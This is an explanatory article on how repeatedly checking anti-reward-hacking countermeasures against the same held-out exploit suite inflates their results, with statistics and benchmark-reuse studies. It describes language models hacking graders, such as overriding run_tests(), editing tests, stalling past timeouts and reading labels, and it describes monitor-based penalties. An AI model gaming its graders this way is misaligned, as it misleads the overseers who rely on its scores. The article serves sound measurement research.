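# Overfitting anti-reward-hacking methods to a reused held-out test suite

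## What a held-out exploit suite is and how repeated use spoils it

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and shifts towards behaviour that gets higher rewards. Researchers test methods against reward hacking on a held-out exploit suite, a set of tasks with known grading flaws that they keep out of training. The first test is an independent measurement. If the researchers use the results to guide each revision and then retest on the same tasks, each round makes the measurement less independent, and a method can come to look better on the suite than it would on new tasks.

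In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a simple case of reward hacking from programming puzzles on the website LeetCode. The model is asked to write a function, such as one that returns the median of two sorted lists, and is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. A correct solution earns 3.5 points. But if the answer contains its own definition of run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one, so the model can earn the same 3.5 points for a wrong median by defining a version that checks nothing. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on these puzzles ten times, with different random seeds and nothing to discourage hacking. It learned to hack in all ten runs.

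A countermeasure is a training method meant to reduce reward hacking. Many countermeasures use a monitor, which is either a second language model or a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. The monitor flags suspected hacks, and the training process either subtracts a penalty from the reward for those attempts or drops them. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges, compares penalties with inoculation prompting and data filtering. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards, so that the behaviour stays tied to the instruction. Data filtering removes hacked examples from the data the model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. All of these approaches kept hacking below 20% in that testbed.

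To test a countermeasure against reward hacking, researchers need tasks in which hacking is possible and recognisable. An exploit environment is a task with a known flaw in its grading, and an exploit type is a family of environments that share one kind of flaw, such as test files that the model can edit. A held-out suite is a set of exploit environments that no model has trained on.

Researchers often hold out whole exploit types because a model can learn to avoid one exploit and still use others. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, split 26 exploit types into 13 for training and 13 for testing, and fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of the training exploits. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the held-out cases without being asked to hack. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%, although both models reached about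 35% when the prompt asked for hacks. So in some models, hacking learned on some exploit types spreads to others. The developer of a countermeasure wants to know whether learning to avoid exploits also spreads, which can only be tested on types absent from training.

### The tuning loop

A check is one run of a candidate method on a suite, with some result going back to the researcher. Suppose a team trains a model with the first variant of a penalty method and checks it. The model hacks in 18% of episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at one task. The team reads the transcripts and finds that many of the failures belong to a single exploit type. The model has learned to write programs that stall, because the grader automatically passes any program that runs for more than 100 milliseconds. (EleutherAI's environments include this flaw.)

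These tasks stay out of the training data, but a researcher who has read them adds some training tasks in which stalling loses points, raises the penalty a little, retrains and checks again. The rate falls to 12%. The remaining failures cluster somewhere else, and the team works on those next.

This is adaptive reuse, which means checking repeatedly on the same suite and letting earlier results influence what the team tries next. Part of the fall from 18% to 12% is probably real, since a model that has stopped stalling on this suite should stall less elsewhere. Another part may depend on the particular problems in the suite, the way their prompts hint at the flaw, or luck in the sampled episodes. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score gain that comes from adaptive reuse and disappears on new environments. Because the team sees only the overall rate on this suite, it cannot tell how much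 of the fall belongs to each part.

Information about the suite reaches the method through decisions that look like ordinary engineering, such as choosing the mix of training data or the size of the penalty. Wong and colleagues found that swapping hard puzzles for easier ones cut the share of unmonitored runs that turned to hacking from 100% to 60%, so a team has good reason to adjust the mix. In *Countdown-Code*, raising the penalty cut the hacking rate of one 7-billion-parameter model from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. The drop appears on both sets, so it is probably not luck. But a researcher who tries several penalties and keeps the one that scores best on a suite has fitted the penalty to that suite, much as training fits a model's weights to data, though with far fewer numbers to adjust.

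Checks made while choosing when to stop training are easier to overlook. Hacking can start earlier or later in a training run, and the timing varies somewhat between seeds. A team that saves the model at regular intervals, runs each copy on the suite and keeps the one that hacked least has made one check per copy, though it will probably remember the whole process as a single check.

Finally, choosing which variant to publish can bias the results even if nobody reads the transcripts. If a team tests many equally good variants, one will show the lowest hacking rate by chance, and the team will want to publish that one. The size of the resulting error depends on the number of variants and the number of episodes.

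None of this is misconduct, and testing many settings on one test set is often good practice because it makes them comparable. Wong and colleagues used the same 238 test problems while varying the penalty weight, the monitor's threshold, the form of the intervention and the difficulty of the training data. The problem arises when someone treats the best setting's score as a forecast for new environments. Wong and colleagues have some protection against this because they report the poor settings along with the good ones, judge most of the coding interventions by how many training runs develop hacking, and also tested their design choices in two quite different environments, medical advice and biography writing.

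### Adaptive overfitting, contamination and unrepresentative suites

A suite can also mislead for other reasons, which need different remedies. One is contamination, in which test items or close copies of them enter a model's training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from paraphrases and adds "domain-level" contamination, in which the training data come from the same distribution as the test. This last category is much broader than the usual meaning of contamination. It would include training on a random half of a benchmark and testing on the other half, as well as the LeetCode setup, whose training and test problems come from a single pool.

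Contamination in the narrower sense is a current problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found base models (models not yet fine-tuned) that could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A team that starts from a public base model therefore cannot assume that the model's training data contained no public exploit suite. The effect of such exposure on a hacking rate is hard to predict, because the model might have learned the exploits or learned that these tasks are tests.

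A search of a model's training data can in principle find contamination, but it would not find adaptive overfitting, which comes from the researcher's choices. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a work on the validity of language-model benchmarks, correctly explains that when a whole field works to improve on one benchmark, the surviving methods suit that benchmark, as happens with a repeatedly reused validation set. But it describes the result as "effectively contaminating the benchmark". A reader who takes the phrase literally will look for leaked test items and may declare a heavily reused suite clean.

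*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents small machine-learning problems, each with a tempting shortcut. One problem isolates overfitting to a visible score. Its features are random noise and every label is a coin flip, so no legitimate method can beat 50% accuracy. The agent may submit predictions to a scoring program as often as it likes. By keeping whatever raises the score, it can climb well above 50%, but the entire gain comes from fitting those particular labels. Some agents get the same result more crudely, by reading the labels directly. In the runs that the judges classed as reward hacking, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on data the agent had never seen. A research team choosing among countermeasures faces a milder version of this problem, because its variants usually do differ in quality.

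An unrepresentative suite gives misleading results the first time it is used. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) adapted 154 hard programming problems so that an agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or by editing the test files. Nine of the problems are ambiguous because their tests either reject some answers that the problem statement allows or break the statement's own rules. The three commercial coding agents in the study produced nine clear hacks on these nine problems and five on the other 145. A countermeasure's score on this suite would therefore depend heavily on whether the ambiguous problems were included, even if the countermeasure had never been tuned against the suite.

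*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) shows how widely hacking rates can vary between suites. It tested the same four frontier models on EvilGenie and on ImpossibleBench, a suite whose tests contradict the task description, so that passing them requires cheating. The models hacked at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie and between 78% and 100% of the time on ImpossibleBench. The models' ranking changed too. GLM-5.2 hacked the least of the four on ImpossibleBench but the most on the paper's own suite, where the temptation is a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. A hacking rate therefore describes a model on a particular suite, and a countermeasure that works on one suite may do little on another.

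The arithmetic for separating these faults comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of two well-worn test sets and split the difference between a model's error on the old set S and on the new set S′ into three parts. Write D and D′ for the populations from which the two sets come, and L for the error rate:

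L(S) − L(S′) = {L(S) − L(D)} + {L(D) − L(D′)} + {L(D′) − L(S′)}

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old test overstates a model's performance because someone adapted the model to it. The second is the distribution gap, which appears if the new items are systematically harder or easier. The third is sampling error, which arises from the chance selection of items in the new set. For exploit suites, L can be read as the hacking rate.

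A fresh suite, made of new environments that follow the old specification and have never guided a decision, exposes adaptive overfitting, but a gap between the old and new scores could also come from contamination, which disappears on new items too. Recht and colleagues treat training on the test set as the extreme case of the adaptivity gap. If the specification is unrepresentative, the fresh suite inherits the problem, so the two scores agree and both mismeasure the hacking that matters in use. The scores can also agree because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, if this leads the model to behave equally well on both suites.

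### How large current suites are

ImageNet's replacement test set has 10,000 images. Exploit suites are much smaller, and they contain fewer distinct flaws than test cases. EleutherAI has since enlarged its collection, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on longer jobs such as searching server logs, where the shortcuts include skipping a required step or reading the grader's files.

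| Suite | Tasks | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, first version | about 750 problems | 13 training types, 13 held-out types |
| EleutherAI, later version | 674 training and 611 held-out problems | 14 training types, 12 held-out types |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | 992 training and 238 test problems | one, the same in training and test |
| Thaman | four task families of six steps each | six categories of observed exploit |
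| Gabor and colleagues | 154 problems | visible tests that agents can hardcode or edit |
| Roth and colleagues | 89 tasks | two planted hacks |
| Prasad and colleagues | three task families | one shortcut per family |

These counts somewhat overstate how much the suites test. EleutherAI dropped two of its 12 later held-out types because the problems were of low quality, and left two more out of its main analyses because careless code can trigger those flaws without any intent to cheat. That left eight types, one with only 16 problems. The researchers also caution that their training and test exploits are closely alike in style and format, though they differ in mechanism. The LeetCode setup holds out problems but not flaws, so it can show that a countermeasure works on new puzzles with the run_tests() loophole but provides little evidence about other loopholes.

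Running an agent more times does not make up for testing it on only a few shortcuts. Prasad and colleagues ran each agent 180 times, which estimates its average on three shortcuts quite well but doesn't show how it would behave on a fourth. When runs are expensive, the number of runs and the number of shortcuts both stay low. Thaman puts the cost of one episode with a frontier model at $5 to $50, and so gave each model only 40 independent task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks. Thaman warns against ranking models whose exploit rates are as close as 0.7%, 0.8% and 0.9%. A team tuning a countermeasure will often see differences about that small between variants.

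### A running example

Suppose a team has a suite of realistic size, with 12 held-out exploit types and 50 episodes for each. Each check runs all 600 episodes and gives an overall hacking rate and a separate rate for each type. If the outcome of one episode changes, the rate for its type moves by 2 percentage points and the overall rate by about 0.17 percentage points.

The team tries 40 variants of one countermeasure, which differ in data mix, penalty weight and stopping point. It checks each variant once on the full suite before deciding what to try next. The 24,000 episodes would cost between $120,000 and $1.2 million at Thaman's prices, or about $27,000 at the little over a dollar per run that Roth and colleagues paid. At either price, the team would rather reuse the old suite than pay to build and run a second one.

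After the fortieth check, the team publishes the variant with the lowest overall hacking rate and reports that rate as its result. It also states, truthfully, that no model trained on any of the 12 exploit types.

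## Estimating how far repeated checking inflates a result

The team in the running example publishes the lowest of 40 hacking rates, which is probably too low. We can estimate roughly how much too low with fairly simple statistics, starting with one check of one variant.

### The error in a single check

Suppose a variant would hack in 30% of episodes if the team could run it on an unlimited supply of tasks like those in the suite. A check of 600 episodes will usually miss that figure by a little. The standard error, σ, is the typical size of the miss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for outcomes that are either yes or no:

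σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of independent episodes. With p = 0.30 and n = 600, σ is 1.9 percentage points. About 95% of checks land within 1.96σ of the truth, which in this case means between roughly 26% and 34%. Misses in the two directions are about equally common, so a single check has no tendency to make a variant look good.

### The best of many variants

Suppose all 40 of the team's variants truly hack 30% of the time. The variant with the lowest measured rate is then the one whose measurement error, by chance, lowered its rate the most. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

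If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's rate is too low by c(k) × σ on average, where k is the number of variants and c(k) is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. A common approximation for c(k) is √(2 ln k). It shows how slowly the inflation grows with k, but it is too high for the number of variants a research team is likely to try. For four variants it gives 1.67, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, but the correct value is 1.03. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a closer approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴, in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For 40 variants it gives 2.16.

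The best of the 40 variants therefore looks about 4 points better than it is (2.16 × 1.9). The team would publish a rate near 26%, and a countermeasure that did nothing would appear to cut hacking from 30% to 26%. The cruder formula gives an inflation of 5 points. Both figures are averages over many imagined projects, so the inflation for a particular team may be larger or smaller.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models shared the top score of 79.2%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from the benchmark, ranked the models again on each set and recorded how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. From this they estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high. During 2025 the typical new leader beat the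 previous one by only 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates of the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

The best-of-k formula would give an inflation of nearly 5 points for 173 equally good models with independent errors. The estimate for SWE-bench is much smaller because most of the 173 models had little chance of coming first, and because they all attempted the same tasks and tended to fail on the same ones. Forty versions of one countermeasure are probably closer to each other in quality than 173 unrelated models are, which increases the inflation, but they may also make more similar errors, which reduces it.

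### Why the number of exploit types matters more

The standard error of 1.9 points was calculated as if the 600 episodes were independent, but they come in 12 groups of 50, and the episodes in each group share a flaw. A variant that has learned to leave test files alone will probably do so in most of the 50 episodes where it could edit them, and one that hasn't may edit them in most of those episodes.

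Suppose the 12 types are equally tempting on average, but each variant does better on some and worse on others, so that its 12 measured rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of those rates has a standard error of 15/√12, or 4.3 points. The best of 40 variants then looks about 9 points better than it is, and the team would publish a rate near 21% for a variant that hacks 30% of the time on new exploit types. The 15 points are illustrative, and a team can replace them with the spread in its own results.

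| Variants (k) | √(2 ln k) | c(k) | Inflation in points if only episodes vary (σ = 1.9) | Inflation in points if variants differ by exploit type (σ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 2.72 | 2.16 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 4.7 | 10.9 |

A reader who does not know whether a team tried 40 variants or 100 can still estimate the inflation reasonably well, since the estimates for the two counts differ by at most 1.5 points. Using the wrong standard error affects the estimate much more.

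The right standard error depends on the claim. If the team claims only that its variant hacks less on these 12 flaws, the uncertainty comes from the episodes and 1.9 points is about right. But people build held-out suites to learn about exploits that are not in them, and for that purpose the 12 types are a sample of 12 from a larger population of possible flaws. The winning variant wins partly because its strengths happen to match these 12, and a different 12 would have favoured a different variant. Even a standard error of 4.3 points may be too small, because researchers include the flaws they have thought of instead of drawing exploit types at random.

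Running more episodes for each exploit type would lower the inflation by less than one point. With 50 episodes per type, a measured rate near 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and this noise makes up part of the 15-point spread. With enough episodes to remove the noise, the spread would still be about 13.5 points and the inflation about 8.4 points. Rerunning only the winner on the same 12 types would also help little, since a variant that happened to suit those types will suit them again. Doubling the number of exploit types to 24, with 50 episodes each, would lower the inflation to 6.6 points.

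Survey statisticians describe such grouping with the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. In the running example the factor is 5.4, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.09. Even this weak correlation between episodes of the same type reduces 600 episodes to the equivalent of about 112 independent ones.

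Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this correlation from the data. They were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. With few groups, the method tends to underestimate the error. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, a significance test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has one of 8% to 12%. A suite with 12 exploit types falls in the range of 11 to 20 groups.

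### Shared errors and real differences between variants

The figure of 9 points assumes that the variants' errors are independent. In a real suite, some exploit types will be used by every variant and others by almost none. If a suite has too many of the widely used types, all 40 rates rise together, which makes each rate a worse forecast but does not help any one variant get the best score. To estimate the inflation, a team should subtract the average rate for each exploit type from each variant's rate on that type, then measure the spread of what remains. If three quarters of the error variance were common to all the variants, the inflation would be half as large.

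A good reason to run every variant on the same tasks is that it reduces how far the winner's score is inflated. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares eight configurations of one language model using 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When the questions were split so that each configuration got 8 of its own, the highest score exceeded the best configuration's true score by 18.9 points on average. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the excess was 3.1 points. Part of this improvement comes from giving each configuration a longer test, and the rest comes from the errors the configurations share. Across all the paper's settings, which also included other kinds of classifier, sharing questions reduced the excess by a median factor of 4.9.

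Viakhirev and colleagues also proved a limit on the average inflation when the errors do not follow a bell curve. For 40 variants with independent errors of equal size, the limit is 4.4σ, about twice the bell-curve figure. In the running example that would be 19 points, although only a very unusual distribution would produce so much inflation.

The calculation also assumes that all the variants are equally good. If some are better than others, the winner's lead is partly deserved. In the model that Hu and Tang use, the real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is

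s²/(s² + σ²)

where s is the standard deviation of the variants' true rates and σ is the part of the error specific to each variant. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and σ is 4.3. The winner will then look about 11 points better than the average variant, and a little under 4 of those points will be real. So the winner probably is better than most of its rivals, even though its published rate is far too low.

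### When each variant depends on earlier scores

All of this would apply even if the team had written down its 40 variants before the first check. For methods fixed in advance there is also a guarantee that covers every check at once. The chance that one check of n independent episodes misses the truth by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n), a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality, and the chance that any of k checks does so is at most k times as large. Setting that chance to 5% for 600 episodes gives a margin of 7.8 points for 40 variants and 9.0 points for 400. (These are larger than the 4 points above because they cover the worst miss in 95% of projects, and 4 points was an average.)

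The margin of error grows like √(ln k / n), where k is the number of variants tested and n is the number of test examples. Large errors are so improbable that a slightly wider margin covers ten times as many variants. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that 50,000 images are enough to measure more than 257,000 image classifiers, each to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

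But the team looks at each result before designing the next variant, so multiplying by k is no longer valid. A check of 600 episodes has 601 possible scores, and each might have led the team to try a different variant next. The guarantee has to cover every variant the team could have reached, which for 40 checks may be as many as 601³⁹. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to k, so the guaranteed margin grows like √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Dwork, Feldman and others began the formal study of this difference with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

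A wide margin doesn't by itself show that errors of that size can occur. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a construction that produces them. Imagine a test of n yes-or-no questions whose hidden answers are coin flips, like the labels in the *BAITBENCH* problem. Someone who can see only total scores proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that scored above 50%, which will be about half of them.
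3. On each question, take the majority answer among the sets kept.
4. Submit the majority answers as a new entry.

Each set that survives the second step agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, by an amount proportional to 1/√n. For 600 questions, the average excess is about 1.6 percentage points. In the majority vote, these excesses add up in proportion to the number of sets, while the random disagreements among the sets partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. The net gain is therefore proportional to √(k/n), and it comes entirely from the particular answers on this test.

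With 600 questions and 40 sets of guesses, a normal approximation puts the majority vote at about 56% and the best single set at about 54%. With 600 sets, the majority vote reaches about 71%, but the best single set only about 56%. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives somewhat lower figures for the majority vote, 67% with as many sets as questions and 55% with a tenth as many. Blum and Hardt simulated the construction with 4,000 hidden labels used to compute the visible score and another 8,000 that were not. The final entry did well on the 4,000 and stayed near 50% on the 8,000.

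Only the last entry in this construction depends on earlier scores. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) classifies analyses by their number of rounds. A round is a batch of questions the analyst fixes before seeing any of their answers. The majority vote needs two rounds, while the team in the running example uses 40 because it reads every result before choosing the next variant.

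A developer of countermeasures could do something similar with good intentions. Suppose the team tests 40 small changes to the training data one at a time, keeps the 20 that lowered the hacking rate and combines them. This is sensible if the changes really help. But if each change only happens to suit a few tasks in the suite, these accidental fits can add up, and the combined variant may score far better on the suite than any single change did, without improving elsewhere. The fits can add up because they depend on features of the suite that stay the same from one check to the next. Luck in the sampled episodes would not add up this way, since the model produces new episodes at every check.

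### Freedman's paradox

In 1983, David Freedman simulated a version of this problem in which an analyst has many possible explanatory variables and an outcome unrelated to any of them. The analyst keeps the variables that have a statistically significant relationship to the outcome, then fits a regression to them using the same data. The regression finds significant relationships where none exist. This result, known as Freedman's paradox, arises because the usual significance tests assume that the analyst chose the variables without looking at the data.

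A held-out set can overstate a classifier's accuracy if it was also used to choose the classifier's attributes. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes that were all noise. Their simulated analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and exceeds one standard error in both, then combines the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier scores more than 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy is 50%.

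The size of the error can be calculated from the screening rule. Noise attributes that pass a threshold of one standard error have an average held-out correlation of about 1.5 standard errors. Adding up 500 of these chance correlations and comparing the total with the remaining noise gives an expected accuracy of 63%. The held-out data was no longer independent for the final test because it had already been used to confirm each attribute.

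### How close ordinary research comes to the worst case

The rate √(k/n) is for the worst-case choice of variants. Ordinary researchers may inflate their results much less, since they don't guess at random and usually have some reason to expect a change to work. Blum and Hardt observe that an analyst who only asks whether the latest version is clearly better than the previous best learns little from each check, so a much smaller error bound holds. Some ways of reporting scores enforce this restraint. Testing similar models also causes less overfitting. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Variants of a countermeasure that differ only in penalty weight may well be at least as similar.

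Studies of old benchmarks have mostly found far less overfitting than the worst case allows, and the same seems to be true of AI agents that do machine-learning research. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found that the agents it studied mostly did not overfit a reused validation set. However, they reliably overfit when they had direct access to its data and were told to maximise the score at all costs.

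Ordinary tuning can produce large errors on small test sets. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and keep the best rewrite whenever it beat the current version on a reused set of test items. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on that set exceeded accuracy on separate items by an average of 13.6 points when the set had 16 items, 7.2 points when it had 64 and 1.7 points when it had 256. For a claim about new exploit types, the running example's 600 episodes are equivalent to about 112 independent ones, which puts the suite between the two larger sets. The comparison is rough because rewriting an instruction differs from retraining a model, but it suggests an error of several points for a team that tunes in the normal way and never tries to exploit the suite.

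## What fresh copies of old benchmarks reveal about test-set reuse

The estimates so far describe possible effects of adaptive reuse on scores, but several research groups have measured its actual effects on benchmarks that thousands of researchers had used for years. They build a second test set by following the original recipe as closely as possible, run existing models on both sets, and check whether scores fall and the models keep their order. A fall in scores means the published numbers were too high for new data of that kind. A change in order is worse, because it means researchers have been choosing the wrong models.

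### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade and often tuned their models directly on the test images. The team took new images from the original sources and reused the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, the source was the photo site Flickr, and the team used only uploads from a similar period. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

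Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models barely changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The main evidence against adaptive overfitting is that both slopes are above 1. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old test images, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most accuracy, and gains on the old set would have shrunk on the new one, giving a slope below 1. The leading CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the era of deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

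A harder test set would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and each image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier's accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising μ lowers the value inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier, which takes a few points off the highest accuracies and many more off lower ones. A shift of 0.45 takes 98.4% to 95.5% and 85.6% to 73.0%, almost exactly the two drops on CIFAR-10. The researchers offer the model as an illustration, not as the true cause, but it shows that one change in difficulty can account for very unequal drops.

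The new ImageNet test set also showed how easily a fresh set can end up harder or easier than the original. Crowd workers judged whether each candidate image belonged to its class, and the team built three versions that differed in how many workers had to agree. In the version matched most closely to the original, workers picked the average image 73% of the time, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. With images picked 85% of the time it was 3.2 points lower, and with images picked 93% of the time it was 2.1 points higher. All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source. Differences in worker agreement don't fully explain the drop on the matched version, since workers picked the original test images only 71% of the time and models still scored higher on them.

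Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot rule out adaptive overfitting in which tuning on a test set inflates every model's score by about the same number of points. The models would then keep their ranking on the new test set, and the slope would stay near 1. To detect such overfitting, researchers would need new items from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

### The lost MNIST digits

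MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, has something close to a fresh copy of its test set. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the original archive of handwriting to test old methods on digits that nobody had tuned against in 25 years.

| Method | Error on the 10,000 official digits | Error on the 50,000 lost digits |
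|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Small fully connected network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet5 (1990s convolutional network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Errors rose slightly for every method, and only VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which were nearly tied, swapped places in the table. Some of the rise is probably unrelated to reuse. Nearest neighbours has very little to tune, yet its error rose about as much as LeNet5's. Yadav and Bottou also found that the official 10,000 digits were not a random sample. Almost half came from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose digits are unusually clean.

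They attribute the stable order to the fact that every method was tested on the same digits. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits missed only by the first and 10 missed only by the second. The second classifier's lead is statistically significant even as one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two classifiers. The calculation assumes that researchers fixed the comparisons in advance. A reused test can therefore still show which of two methods is better long after its scores have stopped being accurate.

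### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The competition website Kaggle avoids the problem of a new test set being harder than the original by splitting each test set, usually at random, into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public score after every submission, but the private score, which decides the winner, stays hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

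The competitions showed little adaptive overfitting. In most of the 34 scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was under 2 points, and either score was about as likely to be the higher one. Gaps larger than chance would produce were more common among the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public part, but they were still small. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions, this top group's public scores were about 1 point too high.

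Five competitions had much larger gaps. In three of them, the public or private part had at most 209 examples. Another had a faulty split, and the fifth used brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these aside as outliers and suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as reasonable protection against adaptive overfitting.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of the site's data, warns that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. It identifies the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores, but a large gap can also arise because the organisers used different data for the final stage. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the study by Roelofs and colleagues as evidence that public scores predict the private ranking. That claim goes further than the study,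 which deliberately did not analyse changes in rank because noise alone will reorder entries when many are almost tied.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

These studies all infer the effect of reuse from a whole community's past work. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) produced the effect deliberately. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, then picked one winner by validation score and another by test score.

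Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller benchmark in which models judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The two procedures gave the same result in almost half the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because they had chosen the same settings, but in only 13% of the MRPC runs. The same type of model ranked first under both procedures on all five benchmarks. When the team ran the CIFAR-10 winners on the new test set that Recht and colleagues had built, the advantage of tuning on the original test set vanished, as expected from the definition of adaptive overfitting.

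Fregonara and colleagues point out that random search is a weak form of reuse, because no setting depends on an earlier score. Their experiment therefore measures the winner's curse for 30 variants, but not any further overfitting from a researcher using earlier results to choose what to try next.

### Why reuse did so little damage

One explanation is that researchers mostly test models that resemble each other. Mania and colleagues measured this similarity on ImageNet and calculated how many more models a test set can be used to evaluate because of it. The usual guarantee adds up every model's chance of a large error in its test score, so it counts overlapping chances repeatedly when models share most of their mistakes. Mania and colleagues instead start with the first model's chance of a large error and add, for each other model, only the chance that it has one when the first does not.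 With 85% agreement between models, ImageNet's test images can support about four times as many models as the usual guarantee allows.

Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million. Real models don't quite fit this assumption, although all 66 in the study correctly classified the same 27.8% of the images. Both numbers are for models chosen in advance. Mania and colleagues note that with adaptive reuse, the number of models a researcher could have reached is easily 100 million. Even the larger figure is therefore not excessive.

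The effect of similarity on the winner's curse is easy to calculate for two equally accurate models. Only the items on which one succeeds and the other fails can separate their scores, so the difference has a standard error of

√((1 − η)/n)

where η is the share of items on which both succeed or both fail and n is the number of items. For 50,000 images this is 0.17 points at 85% agreement, compared with 0.28 points at the 62% expected from independent errors. Similarity helps here, but most of the precision comes from the number of images.

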